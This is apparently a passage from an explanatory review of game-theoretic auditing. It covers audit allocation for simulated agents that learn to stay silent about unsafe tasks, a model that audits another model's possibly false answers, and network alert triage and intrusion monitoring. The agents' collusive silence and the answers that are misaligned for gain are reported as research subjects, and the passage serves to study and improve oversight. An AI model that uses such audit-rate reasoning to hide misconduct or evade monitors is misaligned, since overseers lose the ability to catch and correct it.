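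With many applicants, there may be several equilibria, and the agency cannot choose among them. Das and colleagues assume that the applicants settle on the one that is worst for the agency. An optimal policy may then not exist, as in a security game where the attacker breaks ties against the defender, but a fast algorithm can get as close to the optimum as the agency likes. Under their assumptions, the agency gains nothing by waiting to see all the claims before it sets the audit rates.

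Casheekar and Tangirala's agents depend on one another more directly, because they share a reward for every completed task, safe or unsafe. Several agents witness each task, and any witness can stop it by reporting it, but the whole team then loses the reward. An auditor checks agents at random and fines those that stayed silent about unsafe tasks. In the experiments, 64 simulated agents have already learned to stay silent, and the auditor's goal is for further training to teach them to report.

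In this game, dividing audits evenly can fail to make agents report. Suppose two groups of agents, X and Y, witness every task, and the tasks earn the team 10 in total. The auditor can impose expected fines of 12. If she divides them equally, each group gains by staying silent as long as the other does, because by reporting it would avoid only 6 in fines and give up 10 in rewards. If she assigns 11 to X and 1 to Y, X does better by reporting, whatever Y does. Once X reports, no unsafe task is completed, so Y would earn nothing by staying silent and would still face an expected fine of 1. Y therefore learns to report too.

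The researchers used this reasoning to design a method that finds an order in which groups can learn to report and places audits where each group needs them. They compared it with uniform audits on the same budget, using 24 simulated networks and eight runs per network. At the end of training, the agents completed 57.41% of unsafe tasks under the method and 99.98% under uniform audits. An allocation designed to make silence as unprofitable as possible for every coalition of agents barely improved on uniform audits, with 99.62% of unsafe tasks completed.

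The gain of 42.57 percentage points at equal cost is large, but the method still failed in most runs. A run counted as a success if the agents completed fewer than 1% of unsafe tasks and at least 90% of legitimate ones. The method succeeded in 22 of 192 runs, and uniform audits succeeded in none.

In another set of experiments, with eight times the budget, the method succeeded in 44 of 48 runs and uniform audits succeeded in 41. Uniform audits seem to catch up once there are enough of them, as they did in the earlier example of fraud at eleven locations. But the two policies had also become more alike, because the researchers used the larger budget to raise every agent's audit probability by the same amount, which made most of the method's audits uniform.

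Using a single random draw to decide for all the agents whether to report had a larger effect than the allocation, and it needed no extra audits. When the agents shared one neural network but each chose independently, they succeeded in none of 48 runs, compared with all 48 when they used the single draw. However, with a single draw the team reports everything or nothing, which would not work if safe and unsafe tasks arrived together.

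The agents in these experiments are very small neural networks making one decision at a time, and the auditor knows which situations are unsafe and who witnesses each task. Giving the auditor the wrong witnesses for 10% of tasks raised the share of unsafe tasks completed from 51.20% to 66.45% in the set of experiments that tested this. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on language-model agents.

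### Why heavier penalties can mean fewer audits

An auditor who announces her policy and keeps to it can need fewer audits if she raises the penalty, but the result is different if she decides each time whether an audit is worthwhile. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game in which one AI model answers questions and another decides whether to audit the answers. Training rewards both models, so the auditor's behaviour also depends on its incentives.

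Let b be what the first model gains from a misaligned answer, such as a persuasive but false one, and let s be how much worse off it is when an audit exposes the answer. The auditor receives c for catching a misaligned answer, pays a for every audit and loses f for auditing a good answer. If b is less than s and a is less than c, the equilibrium is

audit rate = b / s

share of aligned answers = (c − a) / (c + f)

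Suppose b is 2, s is 10, c is 9, and a and f are both 1. The auditor then checks 20% of answers, and 80% of answers are aligned. Doubling the penalty s halves the audit rate to 10% but leaves the share of aligned answers at 80%. The first model mixes aligned and misaligned answers only if the expected penalty exactly offsets its gain from misaligned ones, so a heavier penalty requires fewer audits. The auditor checks some answers and skips others only if misaligned answers are just common enough to make checking worthwhile, and that threshold doesn't depend on the penalty. To get more aligned answers, the designer has to change the auditor's rewards.

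The auditor could remove the problem by committing to an audit rate. With the original penalty, committing to check 21% of answers would make aligned answers the better choice every time, and a heavier penalty would then allow fewer audits without any loss. Maschler's inspector gained the same advantage by announcing the inspection probabilities.

The equilibrium is also unstable in general, so two models that learn from each other may never settle there. Agarwal and colleagues therefore adjust the rewards during training. In tests on programming tasks, this reduced false answers by up to 52%. The tests compared ways of setting rewards, so they did not measure the gain over uniform auditing.

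### Alerts and network traffic

Network security staff receive more alerts than they can investigate, and most are false alarms. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) models this problem as a game in which an auditor of a sensitive database decides which types of alert to examine first, and would-be intruders respond by changing their behaviour or giving up.

The more false alarms a type of alert produces, the more investigations it takes to cover a given share of those alerts. Suppose a type A attack is worth 10 to an intruder and a type B attack is worth 6. On a normal day the system raises 20 type A alerts and 80 type B alerts, and staff can investigate 20 of them. Choosing alerts uniformly covers 20% of each type and gives an expected loss of 8. Investigating every type A alert reduces the loss only to 6, because the intruder switches to type B. The best division is about 9.6 investigations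 of type A and 10.4 of type B, which gives an expected loss of 5.2. It covers 48% of type A alerts but only 13% of type B, partly because type B produces so many more false alarms.

This division works only while the number of alerts stays the same. If 40 alerts of type A arrive one day, 9.6 investigations cover 24% of them, and the loss rises to 7.6. According to *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019), the first game-based method fixed a strict priority order before seeing how many alerts had arrived. A later method replaced the strict order with a spending limit for each type, and another assumed that both sides knew the number of false alarms in advance. The 2019 work instead trains a policy against an attacker that learns. *SAC-AP* (2022) continues this approach with an attacker who knows the defender's earlier policies and has a limited budget for attacks. Such work tries to beat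 older game-based methods, which would not by itself show a gain over uniform monitoring.

Calculated gains over uniform monitoring can be much larger than in the alert example. In a single randomly generated game in *Disciplined Bilevel Programming*, the optimised allocation reduces the expected loss by about 80% compared with uniform coverage.

Sometimes the best policy is itself uniform, but over a shorter list. *Dynamic Information Flow Tracking for Detection of Advanced Persistent Threats* (2020) models a defender who follows suspicious data through a computer system and chooses where to inspect it. In equilibrium, she inspects only at a *minimum cut*, which in the simplest case is the smallest set of points that blocks every route to the attacker's goal, and she treats those points equally. (Attack-graph models such as the one in *Structured but Fragile* (2026) choose one fixed set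 of controls instead.)

For example, suppose a network has 20 machines, and every route to its database passes through four of them, including exactly one of two gateways. A monitor placed uniformly at random among all 20 machines catches an intruder 20% of the time. A monitor placed at one of the two gateways, chosen with equal probability, catches him 50% of the time. The defender needs an accurate map of the network to do this, but not an estimate of each machine's value.

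Da Dalt and Perrig (2026), in *Strategic Games and Zero Shot Attacks on Heavy-Hitter Network Flow Monitoring*, study programs that look for traffic flows using more than their share of a network. They trained one such detector and an attacker against each other, so that each learned to exploit the other's weaknesses. The attacker's overuse of the network fell from 300% with the original detector to 139% with the jointly trained one. It is unclear how either version compares with uniform monitoring.

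The 139% figure may also be too low, because a trained attacker can miss the best attack. On recorded traffic, an attacker trained specifically against another of the nine detectors achieved an overuse of −21%, while a more flexible attacker that had not trained against that detector reached 162%.
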